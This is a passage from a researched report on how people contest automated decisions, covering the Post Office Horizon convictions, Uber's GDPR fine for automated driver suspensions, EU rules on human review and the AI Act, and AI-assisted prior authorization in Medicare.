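In principle a subpostmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but finding that evidence required error logs and detailed transaction data held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for British computing, considers the presumption exceptionally difficult to rebut and says defendants struggled to get such records. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute.

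Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data before her 2010 trial. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant, and the judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday.

The Post Office's own barrister, Simon Clarke, also advised it in 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to tell courts about known faults. People who had already been convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020. Andrew Green argues in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material* that courts played a part in the concealment, because Post Office lawyers persuaded them in secret hearings that disclosure would not be in the public interest.

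Many subpostmasters recalled the Post Office's helpline or investigators telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. An unexplained shortfall at one branch suggests theft or carelessness, but hundreds of similar ones suggest a software fault. The Post Office kept prosecuting even though it, unlike the defendants, could see the shortfalls at every branch. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they feared that fighting a theft charge would put them in prison, and their pleas then made Horizon look more reliable.

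Human review added little protection in these cases. An investigator, a prosecutor, a judge and often a jury considered each one before a conviction, but they all relied on the same record.

### Why Parliament overturned the convictions

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought most of the cases, and public prosecutors and the benefits department brought others.

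The first breakthrough came in a civil case that 555 claimants, organized by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, brought against the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so many times. Computer Weekly credits the later reversals of convictions to Fraser's rulings in this case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

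Even after the ruling, each person still had to appeal. By January 2024 the courts had overturned only about 93 convictions in roughly three years. At that pace, the remaining 800 or so would have taken more than 25 years. Some of those people had died, others had lost their papers, and many wanted nothing more to do with courts or the Post Office.

The television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, shown that month, made the scandal a national issue, and within days the government promised legislation. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on May 24, 2024, without requiring anyone to appeal. Scotland passed its own law. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) describes the Act as part of the background to the government's review of computer evidence.

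Parliament almost never overrules criminal courts, and ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who had stolen money. The Act also raises the question of how well appeals work when one faulty system leads to hundreds of wrong verdicts, because the courts could correct each verdict but had no quick way to correct them all together.

The Act did not cover about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the reviews of these cases were still unfinished.

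### The presumption in late 2026

The presumption still appears to be law. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), sought views on it from January to April 2025. The government had not announced a reform when the House of Lords debated the matter on March 10, 2026.

Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that the government would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

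Little seems to have followed the debate. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026), held ten days later, list no item on computer evidence, and neither do those of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). In June, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the rules probably could not abolish it, though they might help defendants obtain records.

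The government's main worry is that computers now produce so much evidence, from phone records to speed-camera readings, that proving each device reliable could create a backlog in the courts. This objection has less force against Chakrabarti's version, which would have automatically admitted evidence that nobody challenged. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

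But abolishing the presumption might not have saved the subpostmasters. The Ministry of Justice has blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Even the old section 69 could be satisfied with fairly little evidence. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu witness could presumably have given similar assurances about Horizon. Guaranteeing defendants access to error logs and to someone who can interpret them may be the more useful reform. In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output "without having proper access to the system".

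The Post Office has stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence, which was much easier than doing without the system. Replacing Horizon had proved slow and expensive, so branches were still running on a version of it in 2025.

### The harm that remained

Some Robodebt victims killed themselves, and their mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission. The 2026 settlement includes a category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. The judge, Jonathan Beach, said no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering. The settlement pays nothing to people who received a letter and then supplied the information the department used to calculate their debts, even if the letter frightened them.

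A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon. Others went to prison, went bankrupt or lost their marriages, and some died before anyone cleared their names. Quashing a conviction restores a person's legal innocence, but it doesn't undo these harms or 15 years of being thought a thief by the neighbors.

Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a simpler program called Capture, which also had faults. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting. It is also unclear whether the lawyers who handled the prosecutions will face consequences. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reported in October that the board advising on Horizon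 compensation doubted whether the regulators have enough power to investigate them.

### Who got the decisions reversed

No single route was enough in either case. The following table lists the ones that mattered most.

| Route | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Old payslips and bank statements, and later the government's own legal advice | Fujitsu's error logs, once the civil claimants obtained them |
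| Courts | The 2019 test cases and the class action | The 2019 civil rulings and the appeals from 2020 onward |
| Journalists | Press coverage from late 2016 | *Computer Weekly* from 2009, and the television drama in 2024 |
| Organized victims | The #NotMyDebt campaign and the class action | The Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance |
| Insiders | Officials who testified to the Royal Commission | A former Fujitsu engineer who testified in the civil case |

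Most of these routes depended on people outside the organization that ran the system. Employers and banks had records that the Australian department did not control. Judges could order disclosure but did not always do so. Reporters and campaigners put victims in touch with each other. Until then, each victim had been isolated, and each case had looked like one person's mistake or crime. In 2009 *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, which together showed a pattern that no single defendant could have shown to a jury.

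The witnesses in the last row were insiders. Lawyers had recorded their doubts about averaging in 2014, and years later a commissioner could ask officials under oath what they had done about those doubts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, could explain that staff had altered branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. If software had done all these people's work, investigators would have had fewer witnesses to question, though perhaps better logs, since software can record everything it does. Horizon's logs existed all along, but they were of little use to defendants until a court made the Post Office hand them over.

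Both cases suggest that insiders should not be relied on too heavily to prevent harm. Officials knew of the legal problem with Robodebt before it started, and the Post Office had Clarke's advice in 2013, but the people who could have stopped the harm mostly carried on or kept quiet. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automation will remove staff who might refuse a harmful order, but the staff in these cases seldom refused. They were more useful afterward as witnesses, when someone from outside had the power to make them answer.

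A right to human review, which European law gives to some people subject to automated decisions, would not by itself have exposed these errors. A reviewer who looked only at the averaged income or the Horizon balance would have confirmed the debt. To find and correct the mistake, the reviewer would have needed a payslip or an error log, and the authority to accept that evidence over the computer's figure.

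## Uber's automated driver suspensions and the European right to human review

In Europe, a person's right to human review comes mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority relied on it to fine Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from the app. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and that fine concerned transfers of Facebook users' data.

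### From 171 complaints to a fine

The case began in France, where 171 Uber drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization that then complained on their behalf to the CNIL, the French privacy regulator. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped the drivers, dates it to 2019. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

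The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. If the software flagged possible fraud, such as a detour to inflate the fare, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. "There was no human assessment here," the authority wrote in a statement that Paganini (2026) quotes in *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

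A detour can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, and someone could have learned this by phoning the driver. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being" (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making these decisions. Drivers who assume a manager has already looked at their case have little reason to ask for a human review.

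Uber disputes the decision. It said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that the practice affected few drivers and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

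That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it excludes drivers whose accounts the software froze on suspicion of fraud. The Dutch authority has not published its own total. Calling the fraud suspensions brief also doesn't rebut the charge that nobody reviewed them. Uber could reasonably argue on appeal that a short suspension is too minor for Article 22 to cover. Banks freeze cards within seconds for similar reasons, and few customers would want them to wait for a person to review each case. But a driver who loses a week's fares may be unable to pay the rent.

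The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine was a little under half the legal maximum of €1.78 billion (4% of turnover). If Uber deactivated 126 drivers for low ratings in each of the five years, the fine works out at about €1.3 million per driver, far more than most of them can have lost. However, a company that expected only to repay lost fares to the few drivers who complained would have little reason to pay for human review.

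Uber had appealed by October 2026, and no court had given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. When the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024, The Jordan Times reported that an appeal suspends the penalty and can take up to four years. On that timetable, the courts might settle the present case in 2030, 12 years after the earliest suspensions. The fine is a penalty, so the drivers will not receive it, but PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek damages for them.

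### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Canceling a contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

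This wording could mean that a person has to object before the right applies. European regulators instead read it as a ban, which a company can break even if nobody complains. The EU Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. The difference matters for people like the Uber drivers, who could hardly object to automated decisions they did not know about.

The second paragraph of Article 22, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The exception for national law is potentially the widest, because a parliament could use it to let software decide every housing allowance in the country.

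Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires a company that relies on a contract or consent to justify automated decisions to offer safeguards. The minimum, reproduced in ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*, is that the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and challenge the decision. Article 22(4) limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Other articles require the company to disclose that it uses automated decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

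The right to contest in Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions, so a driver loses it once a person genuinely takes part in the decision. This is reasonable if that person does the job properly, but it also gives companies a reason to add the least human involvement that a court will accept.

### How much human involvement is enough

In an earlier case against Uber, the App Drivers and Couriers Union supported drivers whom Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, they were to consider facts besides the software's findings. A lower court accepted this as human involvement.

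The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court, 2023). According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court ruled that Uber had made solely automated decisions about three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The court accepted that a human had really intervened in the fourth case, where Uber had interviewed the driver before deactivating the account.

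The court in effect expected Uber to show that its reviewers had reviewed the decisions. In the Robodebt and Horizon cases, claimants and subpostmasters had to disprove the computer's output with records they often could not get. A company whose staff reviewed a decision can much more easily produce evidence that they did so.

The regulators' guidelines also require more than a token review. According to BDK Advokati's summary, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The person affected must have a real chance to give their side before the company decides.

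The requirement to consider all the data matters because an average rating can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a platform removes drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6, and that passengers would give a certain driver 4.7 in the long run. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of *n* ratings has a standard error of 0.8/√*n*. With 50 ratings, this is 0.113, and the driver has about a 19% chance of falling below 4.6 through bad luck. With 500 ratings, the chance is about 0.3%. A reviewer who sees only "4.58" cannot tell whether the driver is bad or unlucky. The reviewer also needs to know how many ratings there were and whether a few hostile passengers pulled down the average.

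Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who has to clear 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, too little for a phone call. The law does not set a minimum time per case. Experiments have tested whether human reviewers catch errors even under better conditions.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter for people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also give the people who oversee their systems the authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This last protection is unusual and sensible, because reviewers who fear for their own jobs are unlikely to override many decisions. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) noted in August that they were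 still doing so.

In *Fairness in the driver seat*, which describes its American process, Uber now also promises that a person evaluates every appeal. To judge whether the promise means much, outsiders would need to know how often these reviewers restore an account and what they look at first.

### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if one company could calculate a score and another could formally make the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

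The court ruled in December 2023 that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing. The ruling also matters outside credit. An employer that buys candidate rankings from a software company, for example, may be leaving the real decision to the seller. Courts will still have to work out how strongly a buyer must rely on a score before the ruling applies.

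In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but the company might meet its duty by telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

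This is a counterfactual explanation, so it has the weakness that Huang and Grote identified, which is that the company could pick a harmless one. The customer might learn that a longer history at the same address would have helped, but not that the model marked down her whole neighborhood. The ruling is still clearly better than an unexplained refusal, since she could at least notice that the company had the wrong address.

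Companies often cite trade secrets to avoid giving explanations. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court ruled that a company must show the alleged secret to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Amsterdam judges had already rejected Uber's argument that explaining its fraud checks would help cheats evade them. A driver who knows exactly which detours trigger an alarm can take slightly shorter ones, but that risk hardly justifies giving honest drivers no explanation.

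Even a court order may not produce an explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to give two drivers the information that appeal judges had ordered it to provide six months earlier. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that Uber had mostly supplied more detail about the human review that the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic. The court let penalties of €4,000 a day keep accruing. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the European ruling on explanations and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

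### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for managing workers, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

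Article 14 thus addresses a problem that Article 22 mostly doesn't cover, that of a willing reviewer with a badly designed tool. A reviewer whose fraud software shows only "high risk" has nothing to check, but one who can also see the route, the traffic and the driver's message to the passenger can form an independent view. However, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and a system can meet the article's design standard even if the people overseeing it never overrule anything.

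Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms them. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, so a company cannot avoid it by having a person sign off, and it covers some people whom Article 22 leaves out. Article 86 does not entitle people to have the decision changed, and they would need another law for that.

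The AI Act is also narrower because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly have fallen outside that definition, and Uber's list of fraud rules might have too. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data however simple the program, so it is the more useful law when a simple calculation causes harm.

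Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 is among the postponed duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk.

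### Loosening the rule

The Digital Omnibus amendment to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, which still had its original wording when Rijo described it in October 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article in a separate part of the same package. The proposal would replace the right in the article's first paragraph with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would weaken the strongest argument against automating contract decisions, which is that automation is seldom strictly necessary. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

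Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D from February 5, 2026. Rijo explains that organizations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data. Organizations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

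For drivers, EU and British law differ mainly in when a person reviews the case. In the EU, a person must consider it before the company suspends the driver, unless an exception applies, whereas in Britain software can suspend the driver first and the driver can then ask for a human review. The British approach saves work, because nobody has to review the many suspensions that drivers accept, and it lets a company stop real fraud quickly. But drivers lose income while they wait, and those who do not know their rights may never ask for a review. The British rule would work tolerably well if a person reviewed suspensions within a day, but much worse if reviews took a month.

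### Single decisions, whole rules and lasting dependence

European law does the most to help people contest individual decisions. It can require an explanation, a chance to reply and a person with the power to reverse the result. But these rights have worked slowly. The Amsterdam drivers needed years of litigation to learn why Uber had deactivated them, and the fine came four years after the conduct it punished had ended. Few people would persist that long, and even much simpler appeals can go largely unused.

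The law has less effect on the rules behind the decisions. Under Article 22, Uber can keep the same rating threshold and remove the same drivers if a person properly considers each case. A regulator can still achieve something the Robodebt tribunal could not, because its finding covers a company's whole practice rather than one person's file. The Dutch authority says Uber has stopped the violations, which should protect drivers who never complained. Uber says it dropped the policies years ago. If so, the fine cannot have caused the change, although the complaints and lawsuits may have.

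The Platform Work Directive comes closer to letting workers challenge a rule. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

None of these laws limits how many decisions a society may hand over to machines. A country could come to depend on machines even if every organization complied with Article 22 by relying on its exceptions. The right to human intervention forces organizations to keep some people who can decide a case, but perhaps very few. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year, people ask for a review of 1% of them, and a reviewer can handle 2,200 cases a year. The agency needs five reviewers, but it would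 need about 455 if people had to take over all the decisions.

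## AI review of medical claims in US Medicare: an appeal that few people use

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can use traditional Medicare, which the government runs, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan. Private plans usually require prior authorization for expensive care, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment. Patients can appeal a refusal, and most appeals succeed, but nearly nine in ten refusals are never appealed.

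Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for care without requiring approval in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), traditional Medicare completed about 628,000 advance reviews in 2024. Since January 1, 2026, a pilot program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required more of them in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and human clinicians to review the requests. The treatments subject to review include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

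Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. They have some evidence, because an earlier program for non-emergency ambulance rides saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and an evaluation found no harm to patients' care.

### How a request passes through WISeR

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, described the review procedure in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). For example, a doctor in Ohio who recommends a steroid injection sends the patient's records either to Innovaccer, the contractor for that state, or to Medicare's regional claims processor, which forwards them to Innovaccer. Software may approve the request by itself, but a clinician with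 relevant expertise must review every refusal.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also skip prior authorization and give the injection, but the contractor will then review the claim before Medicare pays.

The right to a formal appeal begins only when Medicare rejects a claim for payment. Before submitting a claim, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that she may have to pay for the injection, and then give it despite the refusal. A patient without the savings to take this risk has to hope that the doctor will keep resubmitting the request.

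### What a contractor earns from a refusal

CMS pays its ordinary claims processors for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains. WISeR contractors instead receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, puts this share at up to 20% in a lawsuit filing, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026).

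Suppose Medicare has been paying an average of $2,000 for a procedure, and ordinary reviewers used to refuse 3% of claims for it. CMS deducts that 3% from the savings, so a contractor with a 20% share earns

$2,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $388

for a refusal that stands. It earns nothing for an approval.

CMS takes the payment back if a later appeal succeeds, so a wrong refusal that nobody challenges earns the contractor as much as a correct one. A low quality score reduces a contractor's payments by only 5% to 10%, or at most about $39 in this example, according to records that EFF obtained. CMS can also expel a contractor whose audits show too many wrong decisions, which is probably a stronger deterrent if the agency is willing to do it.

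### What the released records show

EFF asked CMS in January 2026 for its contracts with the companies, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. CMS missed the legal deadlines to respond, and EFF sued on March 25. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented about 1,000 pages of the resulting records in September. EFF opposes the way CMS runs the program, but most of these documents come from CMS and its contractors.

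CMS says contractors should answer within 72 hours. Its status reports show that they often took longer, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In the first three months, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer's software wasn't finished when the program began, so the company told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

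CMS also sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. Newsweek journalist Lars Hanson described them in November in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters when CMS wrote to it. Providers in Washington complained that Virtix had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, which leave doctors guessing what evidence would change the result. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The warning letters do not prove that patients lost care they needed.

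EFF's complaint also reports figures from officials in Texas, where contractors approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. If these figures are right, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, which suggests that they did more than sign the software's refusals, although experiments show that reviewers often defer to a machine. EFF contrasts the Texas figures with an approval rate above 92% in private plans. But WISeR covers only procedures that CMS suspects doctors overuse, and traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs refused 23% of requests in 2024.

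The program appears to reduce treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of the program's first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other WISeR procedures fell by 22% in those states and 4% elsewhere. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes WISeR the likely cause. But the effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the care patients missed would have been wasteful.

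CMS is still releasing records. According to EFF, they include contracts, an audit guide and applications from 66 companies, but little is known about how the algorithms work.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Private plans adopted such tools earlier. nH Predict, from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, for example in a rehabilitation center after a fracture. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a proposed class action over nH Predict, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, leads the case. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

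The plaintiffs allege that the algorithm cut off care that patients needed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, that those who did won about 90% of the time, and that the company knew this. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. But internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. This gave staff good reason not to depart from the estimate, even though they had the authority to do so.

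In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the case continue on the argument that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients. The company has since had to hand over internal information. No court has yet found that nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Plaintiffs in a separate case against Cigna allege that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, doctors formally made each decision but had no time to read the files.

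### What the appeal figures can tell us

Private Medicare plans decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. They refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. The appeals succeeded at least partly in 80.7% of cases.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* analyzes newer figures from reports that insurers first had to publish in 2026. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, gives the main results for 2025, when private Medicare plans refused 12% of standard requests, few people appealed, and 67% of the appeals succeeded. The change since 2024 may not be a trend, because the new analysis covers only large insurers and counts standard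 requests separately.

Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of these refusals involved AI, because the reports do not cover it. CMS cites a 2025 survey in which 92% of health insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. That figure is a share of companies, so it does not show how many decisions involved AI. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write that reports of AI-assisted blanket refusals have increased, and call for more transparency about how the tools make decisions.

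The number of wrong refusals that survive depends mostly on the cases nobody appeals. Suppose a plan issues 1,000 refusals, patients appeal 12% of them, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The plan then reverses 96 refusals. If 40% of the 880 unappealed refusals were also wrong, 352 wrong refusals stand. Assuming that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one was rightly refused, appeals have fixed 96 of 448 mistakes, or about 21%. The 40% is only a guess, and other guesses change the result considerably:

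| Share of unappealed refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals that stand | Share of all mistakes that appeals fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88 | 52% |
| 40% | 352 | 21% |
| 70% | 616 | 13% |

The 80% success rate can't replace the guess about how many refusals are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong. Doctors can often recognize a strong case, so they appeal 96 of the wrong refusals and only 24 of the 700 correct ones. The plan again receives 120 appeals and reverses 80% of them, although only 30% of its refusals are wrong.

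A successful appeal may also mean that the doctor sent a document missing from the first request, as KFF points out, in which case the refusal was reasonable given what the insurer had. But some patients with strong cases may be too sick to appeal, so more of the unappealed refusals may be wrong than it appears. In traditional Medicare, only 29% of appeals succeeded in 2022, with rates ranging from 22% for certain hospital outpatient services to 64% for medical equipment.

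The "90% error rate" that people often attribute to nH Predict has the same problem. If only two refusals in 1,000 led to an appeal, the results of those appeals are very weak evidence about the other 998.

### Individual appeals and system-wide audits

Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that individual appeals are a poor way to correct automated decisions. People with money and education are more likely to appeal, and some of them will get correct decisions overturned. In Medicare, a doctor's staff often do the paperwork, so a patient's chances may depend on whether the practice can afford enough staff. Hospitals in Washington told the state hospital association that they had hired more people to handle WISeR.

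The essay also cites research, starting with the psychologist Paul Meehl's in 1954, in which adding human judgment to a statistical formula tended to produce more mistakes. This research counts only partly against appeals, because an appeal can introduce a scan or a doctor's note that the software never had. The essay's own example, Michigan's MiDAS system, gives mixed evidence. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false, which is much better but still terrible.

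The proposed alternative is a mandatory audit of the whole system to measure how often it errs and whom the errors harm. An auditor could draw 400 unappealed refusals at random and have independent doctors read the full medical records. If the doctors judged 40% of the refusals wrong, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The auditor could then order the insurer to fix the software and reopen similar refusals, including those that patients never appealed.

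But if an audit finds that 5% of refusals are wrong, the patient in Ohio still doesn't know whether hers is one of them. An appeal can require someone to give her reasons, listen to her answer and treat her as a person rather than part of an error rate. The Psyche essay prefers audits but acknowledges the force of this demand. Appeals also show auditors where to look and give patients some protection if an agency misleads its auditor, as Australian officials misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt. Audits should be the main way to find errors when so few people appeal, but patients still need a way to contest their own refusals.

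### When approval comes too late

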